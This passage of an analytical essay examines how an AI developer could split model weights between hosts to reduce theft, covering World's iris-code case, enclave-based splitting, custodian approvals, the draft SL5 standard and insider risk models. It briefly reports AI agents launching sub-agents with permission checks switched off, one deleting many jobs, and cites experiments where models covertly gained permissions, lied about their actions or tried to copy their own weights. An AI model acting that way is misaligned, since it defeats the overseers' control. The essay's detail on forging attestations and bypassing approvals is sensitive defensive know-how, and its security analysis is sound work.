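One share-holder was a subsidiary of the Foundation, and the other was Tools for Humanity GmbH, which develops the Orb. Both followed the Foundation's instructions and used Amazon's cloud. BayLDA saw little difference between this and one company with two databases run by two employees. The Foundation objected that its contracts forbade merging the shares and set a penalty for doing so. BayLDA replied that the Foundation could change its instructions or waive the penalty at any time, and that Amazon had not agreed to any such penalty. BayLDA had not yet examined the system in technical detail, but its objections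 concern who controls the share-holders, so better cryptography wouldn't resolve them.

It also wrote that the assessment might change if an independent company processed a share on its own authority. World moved toward that arrangement in 2025. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* names the new operators as Nethermind, a blockchain engineering company, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a research centre at Berkeley. Neither the Foundation nor Tools for Humanity runs a node.

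According to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC*, the Orb now makes the shares itself and sends them separately to the nodes, so no server receives a whole code. World also moved the existing data to the new system by computing on shares, without recreating the plaintext.

Crowdfund Insider describes every node as an Amazon machine, so Amazon may still be able to reach all the shares, even if the operators have separate accounts. The Orb is now the dealer, so whoever controls its software could change it to send a copy of each new code elsewhere.

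### What outsiders could check

World publishes the code for the new system, so anyone can check whether the protocol puts an iris code back together. The operators can confirm that they run the nodes and can refuse to run a program that would send their shares to World. But none of them can find out whether somebody copied the plaintext database before May 2024, because the new system would look the same either way.

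Kenya's authorities went further than Bavaria's. In May 2025, a judge gave the Foundation seven days to delete Kenyans' biometric data and told the data commissioner to oversee the deletion, according to Nairobi Leo's *Gov’t Issues Update on Deletion of Kenyans’ Data Collection by Worldcoin* (2026). The commissioner's office confirmed the deletion in January 2026. Capital FM's *ODPC Confirms Deletion of Kenyans’ Biometric Data by Worldcoin* (2026) reports that it did so after a comprehensive compliance audit. Neither outlet explains how the auditors searched for copies. Auditors may well find a database that everyone had forgotten, but they are much less likely to find one that somebody hid.

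Even so, World had an easier task than a model's owner would have. An iris code is finished as soon as the Orb has computed it, and the system needs it for only one calculation, counting the positions where two codes differ. For codes a and b, that number is

(sum of a's bits) + (sum of b's bits) − 2 × (sum of the products aᵢbᵢ)

The codes 1011 and 1101 have three ones each and share two of them, so they differ in 3 + 3 − 2·2 = 2 places. Hosts can add up the bits without exchanging messages. If no two of three hosts collude, they can compute the sum of products with as little communication as a single multiplication. For a database of a million codes, Bloemen and colleagues estimate that this method reduces communication from about 3 gigabytes to 2 megabytes. With eight H100 graphics processors at each of three hosts, their software made 4.29 billion comparisons per second. World could therefore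 give up the plaintext codes and still run its service.

Even World had a reason to keep images of users' eyes in plaintext. During the period that BayLDA investigated, users could agree to let the project store the images so that they wouldn't have to visit an Orb again if the method for computing the codes changed. Codes made with a new method might not match the old ones, and the project can compute new codes from the images but not from shares of the old codes. Anyone who obtains the images and the program can also recreate the codes, much as a company with the training data and program can retrain a deleted model.

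World would change its method only occasionally, but a model's owner changes the weights in every training run. The owner would have to bring back the plaintext, or train on shares, each time it wanted to improve the model.

### Proving that a copy is gone

An owner can prove that it has a copy of its weights by producing the file, but it has no equally direct way to prove that it has deleted every copy. If one owner deletes its weights and another keeps them on a disk in a safe, both can show an auditor the same empty storage and deletion logs. The auditor can't tell the two owners apart without finding the disk.

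An auditor can verify that a particular device no longer contains the weights. In a proof of secure erasure, the auditor fills a 2-terabyte disk with 2 terabytes of random numbers and then asks for them back. Random numbers can't be compressed, so if the disk returns all of them, it had no room left for the model. The test fails if the disk is larger than labeled, or if it passes the numbers to another machine and fetches them back. To rule out any remaining copy, the auditor would have to identify and test every disk that might have held one.

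Encryption makes deletion simpler. If an owner stores the weights only in encrypted form and keeps the only key in a hardware module, destroying that key makes every stored copy unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. But training machines need the weights decrypted, and someone could have copied them from those machines before the owner destroyed the key. The auditor also has to trust that the key never left the module.

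It would help to have outsiders present from the start of training to record where each copy goes. An auditor who arrives after the release has to reconstruct that history, mostly from the owner's records, for the training cluster, the machines that generated answers for reinforcement learning, the testers' computers and any cloud company involved. Penalties give the owner a reason to keep those records honestly, but a fine of €50,000 would hardly deter a company whose model cost many millions to train.

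## Restricting what the owner's staff and systems can do when they split the weights

An owner that has to keep plaintext weights for further training can still restrict the dealer so that no single person or credential can use it to get the weights. It helps that the splitting program is short enough for two reviewers to read in full, which would be hard to do with all the software that trains a model.

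### A dealer whose operator sees only encrypted data

The splitting program can run in an enclave, which hides its memory from the machine's operator. Suppose the owner stores the checkpoint encrypted and wants to split it between hosts A and B.

1. Two engineers review the splitting program and compile it separately. If their results match, the owner signs the program.
2. An operator starts the program in an enclave, where it creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor computes a fingerprint of the code. It then signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the public key, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This statement is the attestation.
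3. The key-management system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. If they match and two authorized people have approved the release, it encrypts the checkpoint's key so that only this enclave can read it.
4. The enclave decrypts the checkpoint a few gigabytes at a time and splits each weight. It encrypts one share with host A's public key and the other with host B's, and only then lets them out.
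5. Each host decrypts its share with a private key that its own administrators control.

Step 3 is called attested key release. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI chips to support attestation so that a sender can check a chip before trusting it with data.

With this design, the operator of the share generator can no longer copy the weights from its memory. If an engineer adds a line to the conversion program that sends the output to a second address, the program's fingerprint changes and the key-management system withholds the key. If the enclave does the conversion, there is also no longer a plaintext copy in temporary storage.

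If the shares are encrypted before they leave, no storage area ever contains both in readable form. But an engineer could replace host A's public key with their own and read A's share, or replace both hosts' keys and recover the weights. The reviewed program should therefore include the hosts' public keys, so that changing either one changes the fingerprint.

With separate administrators, an engineer who could otherwise change the release rules and collect both hosts' keys would need help inside both companies. But someone who controls the owner's deployment system could still send each host a program that uploads its share after decryption. To prevent this, each host could also use attested key release, and hand over its key only to code that both its own staff and the owner's have approved. The owner could then no longer push an urgent fix without the hosts' approval.

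Dual authorization prevents one person from getting the checkpoint's key just by requesting it, but it doesn't ensure that the second person understands the request. An honest colleague in a hurry may approve an insider's request because it looks like a routine release.

### Faulty enclaves and malicious signed code

A thief who extracts the signing key from a chip can forge attestations. An ordinary computer could then present the approved fingerprint, and once two people had approved what looked like a normal release, the key-management system would send that computer the checkpoint's key. The thief would have the whole model, and the hosts' separate keys would not prevent this.

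Extracting such a key may require physical access, which the owner's own technicians have. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they claim to resist. They add that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so a flaw there could expose the AI chip too. The owner could split the weights on a main processor alone, without an AI chip, but would still have to trust that processor's maker.

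Attestation also can't show that the approved code is harmless. If the reviewers approve a random number generator without noticing that one engineer can predict its output, every enclave will run it with a valid attestation, and that engineer will need only host B's share to recover the weights.

Code can be dangerous even when each part passes review. Suppose an enclave accepts two signed operations. One fills a block of memory with zeros. The other, which engineers normally use to send small updates, exports the difference between the current weights and the block's contents. Someone who runs the first and then the second exports the weights themselves. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and write that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

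The draft suggests having the chip's built-in software check that operations run in an approved order, or combining the operations into larger units that reviewers have verified as a whole. Either should suit a splitting program, which always performs the same steps. The draft leaves open whether they would work for training or interpretability research, where the steps keep changing.

### Counting the custodians

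A key's custodians are the people who approve its use. Suppose each host's share has its own decryption key, and any two of three custodians can approve releasing that key to a new machine. A two-out-of-two rule would also require two approvals, but one custodian's illness could then block a release.

Suppose also that the encrypted shares are easy to download and that the enclaves and signed code work as intended. A thief then needs two approvals for host A's key and two for host B's. The number of people required depends on whether the two panels overlap.

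| Custodians | Minimal qualified sets | Fewest people |
|---|---|---|
| Three for host A, three others for host B | 9 sets of four | 4 |
| One person on both panels | 4 sets of three, 1 set of four | 3 |
| Two people on both panels | 1 set of two, 2 sets of three | 2 |
| The same three people for both hosts | 3 sets of two | 2 |
| Any of these, plus an administrator who can appoint custodians | The administrator alone, plus the sets above | 1 |

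With separate panels, each host has three possible pairs of approvers, so nine combinations of four people can recover the weights. If the same three people serve on both panels, any two of them can recover the weights by approving both requests. An owner that trusts few people that much might well choose this arrangement, and every release would still have two approvals for each host.

An administrator who can appoint custodians can replace two of the three on each panel with accounts they control. They can then satisfy the two-of-three rule and approve both requests without persuading anyone else. To prevent this, the owner can require the existing custodians to approve every new appointment, as long as the administrator can't change that requirement.

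A stronger remedy is to split each decryption key among its custodians, so that using it requires shares from any two of them. The custodians can create the key without a dealer, by distributed key generation. Thiergart and colleagues accept either this kind of split or approval software, but an administrator can bypass the software by editing a list of names, which would not work against a split key.

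The US government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on suggests rotating dual-authorization duties to make collusion harder. With split keys, a custodian who leaves the panel may keep a copy of their share. The remaining custodians should therefore refresh the shares and delete the old ones at each handover. Otherwise, two former custodians could later use the key together.

### Adding the checkpoint store

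All these counts leave out the store the weights came from. If one administrator can still read the plaintext checkpoint, {checkpoint administrator} is a minimal qualified set, so a thief can ignore the custodians. If reading the checkpoint takes two of three approvals, the smallest qualified set has two people, fewer than the four that the separate panels require. Requiring three approvals for each host instead of two would raise that four to six, but the smallest set would still have two people.

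The owner would gain more by adding approvals at the store, but this is harder. The owner may split a model only once per release, whereas training and testing programs read the weights all day, too often for anyone to approve each read. In practice, two people would approve a program that then reads the weights as often as it needs to, so the protection depends on what approved programs can do and where they can send data.

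### The SL5 Standard

The standard by Thiergart and colleagues addresses this problem by restricting every machine with direct access to the weights. It is named after Security Level 5, the highest of five levels RAND defined in 2024. At that level, a developer could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to a billion dollars.

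The machines belong in what the standard calls Weight Enclaves. A Weight Enclave is an isolated network inside a single guarded building, not an area of a processor, and the owner trains, runs and studies the model there. The checkpoint store and the splitting program would both have to be inside.

Only tested and signed code may run inside the Weight Enclaves, and the standard bans interactive coding. A researcher therefore could not open a session and type a command that copies the weights. They would have to write a program, submit it for testing and wait for a signature, which would make exploratory work much slower. Experiments that AI models write run outside the enclaves, in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

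Two people must authorize each operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian with the highest of five clearance levels. Candidates for that clearance fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's. The developer interviews them and their references, and repeats the screening every 13 months. Two authorized people must also be present whenever anyone is in the protected part of the building.

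Each organisation decides which commands need two approvals, with an emphasis on those that involve the models or their keys. This seems to allow the case in the last row of the table, since an owner could require two approvals to copy a checkpoint and still let one administrator appoint the approvers.

The standard also limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, using hardware that software cannot override. Thiergart and colleagues haven't set a figure. A limit of 63 kilobytes per second would make copying the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example take a year, while still allowing about 16,000 tokens of plain text per second, at four bytes each. It would slow theft even by a malicious program that had passed review, unless the thief could also carry out a disk.

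If the splitting program uses a 32-byte seed in place of host A's share, limiting how fast data can leave would do little to protect the seed, which would get out in less than a thousandth of a second. The owner would have to rely on the enclave and the encryption instead.

Version 0.1, from March 2026, is a preliminary draft that covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It leaves the rest to existing government standards and later versions. The task force behind it wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The task force thanks Anthropic's Jason Clinton and OpenAI's chief information security officer, among others, for their contributions, but this doesn't mean either company has adopted the standard.

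Thiergart and colleagues list many questions that they haven't settled:

- whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help
- whether suitable AI chips will be available in time
- whether anyone can secure long-distance connections between sites against a state
- how low the bandwidth limits should be
- how much it is worth when a company certifies its own building

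Self-certification is especially weak against insiders at the owner, because the draft has the company's chief security officer or the site's security manager do the certifying. An owner that splits its weights could ask the hosts to inspect the building where it splits them, since the hosts are separate companies already involved in the process.

### Bandwidth limits and hosts that compute on shares

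The draft standard doesn't address MPC but appears to conflict with it, judging from the draft's rules and the traffic that researchers have measured. Thiergart and colleagues assume that a model is much larger than the data that must cross the boundary, and say that an owner needs other controls when it isn't.

Hosts that compute on shares don't fit that assumption. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the forward pass on a batch of 32 short film-review sentences took 19.7 gigabytes of communication per party. A share of all the model's weights, at eight bytes per weight, would be 2.8 gigabytes, so one batch produced about seven times as much traffic as stealing a share would.

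A limit strict enough to protect the shares would nearly halt the service. If host A had an 8-terabyte share of the trillion-weight model and the owner wanted copying it to take a year, the limit would be about 254 kilobytes per second. At that rate, the traffic for those 32 sentences, which comes from a model some 2,800 times smaller than the trillion-weight one, would take about 22 hours, compared with about 44 seconds for the forward pass on the test network.

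Even if unlimited traffic were allowed only between the two hosts, one host's share could still reach the other, which must not have it. Inspecting the traffic is difficult too, because shares and masked messages both look like random numbers. The draft also forbids direct network connections between Weight Enclaves in different buildings, so if a machine with one share counts as having access to the weights, two hosts in separate buildings couldn't compute together. Putting both in the same building would comply, but anyone who took control of that building could reach both shares.

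The owner could instead apply the limit only where plaintext weights exist and let the hosts communicate freely. A single share reveals nothing, so this may be a reasonable compromise, but it makes the hosts more dependent on signed code and separate administrators. Sending one 8-terabyte share out of the owner's building over the limited connection, at 63 kilobytes per second, would take four years. The draft requires encrypted physical media for such transfers, so the owner would send each host a disk.

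### What Anthropic says it has deployed

Developers are some way from meeting these rules. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. This was her own impression, as nobody states these levels publicly. She also said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and that strict compartmentalization, as in US government insider programmes, would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice does not reach level 5.

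Anthropic's early post *Frontier Model Security* recommended that nobody have permanent access to critical systems. An employee would get temporary access by asking a colleague and giving a business reason. By May 2025, Anthropic described two-party authorization as part of its own ASL-3 protections, along with limits on outbound bandwidth, rules for making changes, and control over the software on employees' computers. It aimed these measures at thieves who don't work for a state.

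Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a fuller list. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), gives ten controls, including two-party approval for access to the weights, limits on outbound bandwidth, a list of permitted programs, hardware security keys for logging in, and a fresh login every hour for privileged cloud accounts. The ten do not include attested key release or splitting the weights among hosts.

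Two-party approval and the list of permitted programs resemble parts of the restricted dealer, but outsiders can't tell how strict they are because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six. Two-party approval, for example, may have exceptions for certain accounts or programs. According to rud.is, Anthropic still doesn't claim to protect against sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws, and says no leading developer, itself included, can currently stop them.

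The same summary describes an incident in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic wasn't monitoring the employee or the agents, so it found out only from the damage. The summary doesn't suggest that the agents touched any weights, and Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass.

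Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that it had postponed the main training of a new model by more than a month to better protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

Anthropic's plans for isolated networks have also moved forward. In May 2026, it doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and had done less on the matching physical security. It had begun to put the necessary controls into production and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It has given itself until July 2027 to complete most of a longer list of security improvements, but doesn't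 publish the full list.

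## How much theft risk an owner-side insider leaves

Even strict controls leave some chance that someone steals the weights through the owner, and splitting does not reduce it. Splitting is meant to reduce the separate risk of theft at the hosts, so an owner-side insider makes it useless only if the hosts add almost nothing to the total risk.

### A simple risk model

Let a be the chance that someone steals the weights through the owner in a given year, either as an employee or with an employee's stolen login. Let h be the chance that, in the same year, a thief takes whatever one host has. Suppose for now that these events are independent.

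If one host has the whole model, the yearly chance of theft is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − h)

If two hosts have one additive share each, a thief has to get both, which happens with probability h². The yearly chance becomes

1 − (1 − a)(1 − h²)

The table applies this to two invented owners. The values of a and h are illustrative, not measured.

| | Careful owner, weak hosts | Careless owner, strong hosts |
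|---|---|---|
| a | 2% | 10% |
| h | 5% | 1% |
| Whole model at one host | 6.9% | 10.9% |
| Whole model at each of two hosts | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| One share at each of two hosts | 2.2% | 10.0% |

Splitting the model, rather than giving one host all of it, removes about two thirds of the careful owner's risk but less than a tenth of the careless owner's. In both columns, the risk cannot fall below a. If the careful owner added a third host and required all three shares, the risk would fall from 2.2 to 2.0 per cent, and adding more hosts could not bring it below 2.0.

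Splitting can also raise a, because it adds a share generator, more keys and perhaps a triple supplier, and somebody has to run them. It stops helping once a reaches

(a + h)/(1 + h)

where the a in the formula is the value before the split. For the careful owner this is 0.07/1.05, or about 6.7 per cent, so the new systems would have to more than triple the risk on the owner's side before they cancelled the benefit. The careless owner has much less room. If the new systems raised a from 10 to 10.9 per cent, the split would have achieved nothing.

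### When both hosts fail together

The term h² assumes that a breach at one host makes a breach at the other no more likely. Hosts often use the same software and suppliers, so this is optimistic. Let b be the chance that a thief also gets the second host's share, given that the first host's is gone. The chance of losing both is then h × b. For the careful owner, with h still at 5 per cent, the results are:

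| b | Chance of losing both shares | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 1% | 3.0% |
| 40% | 2% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 5% | 6.9% |

If the hosts always fail together, the split protects the model no better than keeping all of it on a single host. At 40 per cent, the split still removes about two fifths of the risk.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists real attacks that show how one flaw can expose many companies. A 2022 breach of Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, potentially exposed up to 366 of its customers. In another case, attackers used a cryptographic key they had obtained to forge login tokens for Microsoft's Outlook and get into the accounts of dozens of organisations. Log4Shell, a flaw in very common logging software, existed for nearly a decade before it was disclosed, and criminals were already exploiting it by then.

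In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, attackers hid a back door in an update to the company's software, and 18,000 organisations installed it. Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher who worked on the 2024 study, said in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the attackers then picked more than 200 valuable targets and controlled each intrusion by hand. If two hosts had both installed that update, an attacker who wanted the model would have picked both.

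Physical attacks are less likely to spread from one host to another. RAND describes a data centre in Chicago where robbers overpowered a guard and took servers, the fourth break-in there in two years. Robbers who did the same at one host would get only one share.

If the careful owner's hosts kept the same shares for five years, each host would have a 22.6 per cent chance of a breach, and the chance of losing both shares would be 5.1 per cent. If the hosts refreshed their shares every year, the chance of losing both would fall to 1.2 per cent. The chance of theft through the owner over the five years would be 9.6 per cent either way. The figures for losing both shares assume that the thieves behind any two breaches would pool what they stole, which unrelated thieves probably wouldn't do.

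The host breaches on RAND's list show that h isn't zero, but they don't show how large it is, because the list includes only successful attacks and doesn't count the hosts that nobody breached. Most of the breaches also involved email, customer records and other ordinary business data, which tend to be much smaller than a frontier model.

RAND counted one known leak of a leading model by mid-2024, and arguably two: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Meta had given LLaMA's weights to outside researchers who applied for them, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Both leaks therefore resemble theft at a host more than theft by the owner's staff. A share might have been enough for Mistral's customer, which presumably wanted to use the model, but the researchers needed all of LLaMA's weights to study them.

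### Routes through the owner's people

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, five of which work through people. A thief can bribe or persuade an employee, threaten one, or train an agent who then applies for a job. The thief can also pay executives to approve access, or gain leverage over the whole company, for instance as an investor who insists on a joint project. Dual authorization does little against paid executives if they choose the approvers.

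According to Nevo, recruiters find out what an employee already believes and invent a story to match. They rarely ask the employee outright to betray the company. They might tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a leak would remove the companies' financial incentive to race. An employee who wants more openness might meet a supposed journalist who promises to report on the model but never release it. The recruiter may begin by asking for a small favour that breaks a minor rule, and later threaten to report it.

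According to a US Defense Department report cited by RAND, people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data. An owner can lower *a* somewhat by making it easy for colleagues to report such behaviour.

The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but we can't derive a value for *a* from their ratings. RAND scored each route from 1 to 5 by how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. An AI developer may have better security and may face many more attempts. An operation that counts as a success can also be just one step towards getting the weights.

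### Fewer copies and fewer people

Much of RAND's advice is about giving a thief fewer places and people to target. A forgotten copy on a poorly protected server can make all the other protections irrelevant. RAND's examples of exposed data include 38 terabytes that Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally left open in 2023. At the second of its five security levels, RAND wants the owner either to prevent unapproved copies or to search its network for them regularly. At the third level, the first meant to withstand insiders, the owner keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and employees can't make more copies themselves.

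The third level also limits access:

- up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights, through a connection that restricts how much data comes out
- up to 50 may work with the weights directly, on an isolated network
- up to 20 may make copies, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy

RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher on the restricted connection, and no more than about 50 such accounts. It also advises the owner to treat the model as at least ten times smaller than its file, because a thief could manage with rounded weights or part of the model. For the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example, that means planning for a theft of 200 gigabytes. One researcher would need almost 17 years to take that much, but 50 researchers, or a thief who controlled all 50 accounts, would need only four months.

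Some of the experts insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the owner cuts the number of people who can access them to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or too costly.

Public figures on actual access are scarce and imprecise. In August 2024, Nevo said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the labs he thought took security most seriously, but he didn't name a company. Oliver Habryka's figure of 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders at Anthropic was an outsider's estimate. Both figures may overstate how many people can now copy the weights on their own, since Anthropic has said it requires two people to approve access.

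Nevo used a calculation to argue that hundreds of people are too many to have access to the weights. Suppose a chief executive is 98 per cent sure that each of 50 employees would not leak the model. If all 50 can read the weights, the chance that none leaks it is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. Nevo doubted that any chief executive knows 50 people that well.

His 98 per cent has no time period, so it can't be used directly in the model above. Suppose instead that each person with full access has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of stealing the weights or letting a thief use their login. The table uses this number, which is also invented, for a and keeps h at 5 per cent.

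| People who can copy the weights alone | a | Risk with the whole model at one host | Risk with shares at two hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 30% | 26% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 6.9% | 2.2% |

An owner with 300 such people would reduce its risk far more by cutting that number to 20 than by splitting the model. After that, splitting would remove most of the remaining risk. The calculation treats each person as an independent risk, which is doubtful because one flaw in the login system could expose all of them at once.

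### What one insider took from Google

A recent criminal case involved an insider who stole AI technology, though apparently not model weights. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he stole thousands of pages of confidential information. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* lists the subjects, which do not include weights: Google's AI chips, its graphics-processor systems, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

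Ding had access to this material through his job. He uploaded files to his personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023, and copied the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google. By then he had founded a company in China. Prosecutors said that while he was there promoting it, he had an intern use his Google badge so he would seem to be in the office.

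In August 2026, the judge overturned the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The seven trade-secret convictions remained, and in September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

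The case shows that an engineer at a large company with a strong security team could move secret files to a personal account for almost a year. It is weaker evidence that anyone could do the same with weights. The 2025 indictment mentions more than 1,000 files. Even at 10 megabytes each, 1,000 files would total 10 gigabytes, or half a per cent of the 2-terabyte model. A monitor that missed those uploads might still detect someone copying out the whole model.

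A thief with such documents may not need the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to the methods and know-how behind a model. It reports that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival who stole the latest methods could train a similar model with much less computing power. Owners can keep weights on a few secure servers, but methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The experts consulted for the study rated theft through people as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Splitting the weights doesn't protect the methods, and *a* in the model doesn't include this kind of theft.

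### AI agents with deployment credentials

An owner may also give an AI agent the credentials to deploy a model, which makes the agent an insider too. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) define insider risk as authorized access combined with actions that cause harm, whether intended or not. They cite experiments in which models covertly gained extra permissions, lied about what they had done, or tried to copy their own weights elsewhere. Most existing insider programmes define an insider as a person, so they may not cover software. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing agents under adversarial conditions, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that limit the harm if both testing and monitoring fail. They caution that behaviour in such tests doesn't necessarily carry over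 to real use. Their advice is for US government agencies and contractors that use AI, not for developers guarding weights, but the same reasoning applies to a deployment system, where an agent that can send signed programs to both hosts could collect both shares. An owner also shouldn't let two copies of one model approve each other's requests, because whatever misleads one copy will probably mislead the other.

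### What public data can't settle

Nobody outside the companies can work out a from the public record. The owner may not notice a theft, and has little reason to announce one it does discover. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A list of known cases therefore undercounts thefts, and nobody can turn it into a yearly rate without knowing how many people had access. The same problems apply to h and b. No public data show how much splitting would raise a, because no developer is known to serve a frontier model this way.

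An owner can still decide whether to split without knowing a precisely. As long as the split doesn't raise a and the hosts are independent, it lowers the yearly risk by

(1 − a) × h × (1 − h)

With h at 5 per cent, the benefit is 4.7 percentage points if a is 1 per cent and 3.8 points if a is 20 per cent. The benefit depends mainly on the hosts. The owner needs to know a mainly to judge how much risk would remain.

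An owner could also test whether the new systems make theft through its own staff easier. RAND recommends hiring a skilled outside team to try to steal the weights, including attempts that start from an insider's access. The owner could hire such a team once before building the splitting systems and once afterwards. If the team gets the weights more easily the second time, splitting has probably raised the risk of theft through staff, though two attempts are too few to measure the increase.
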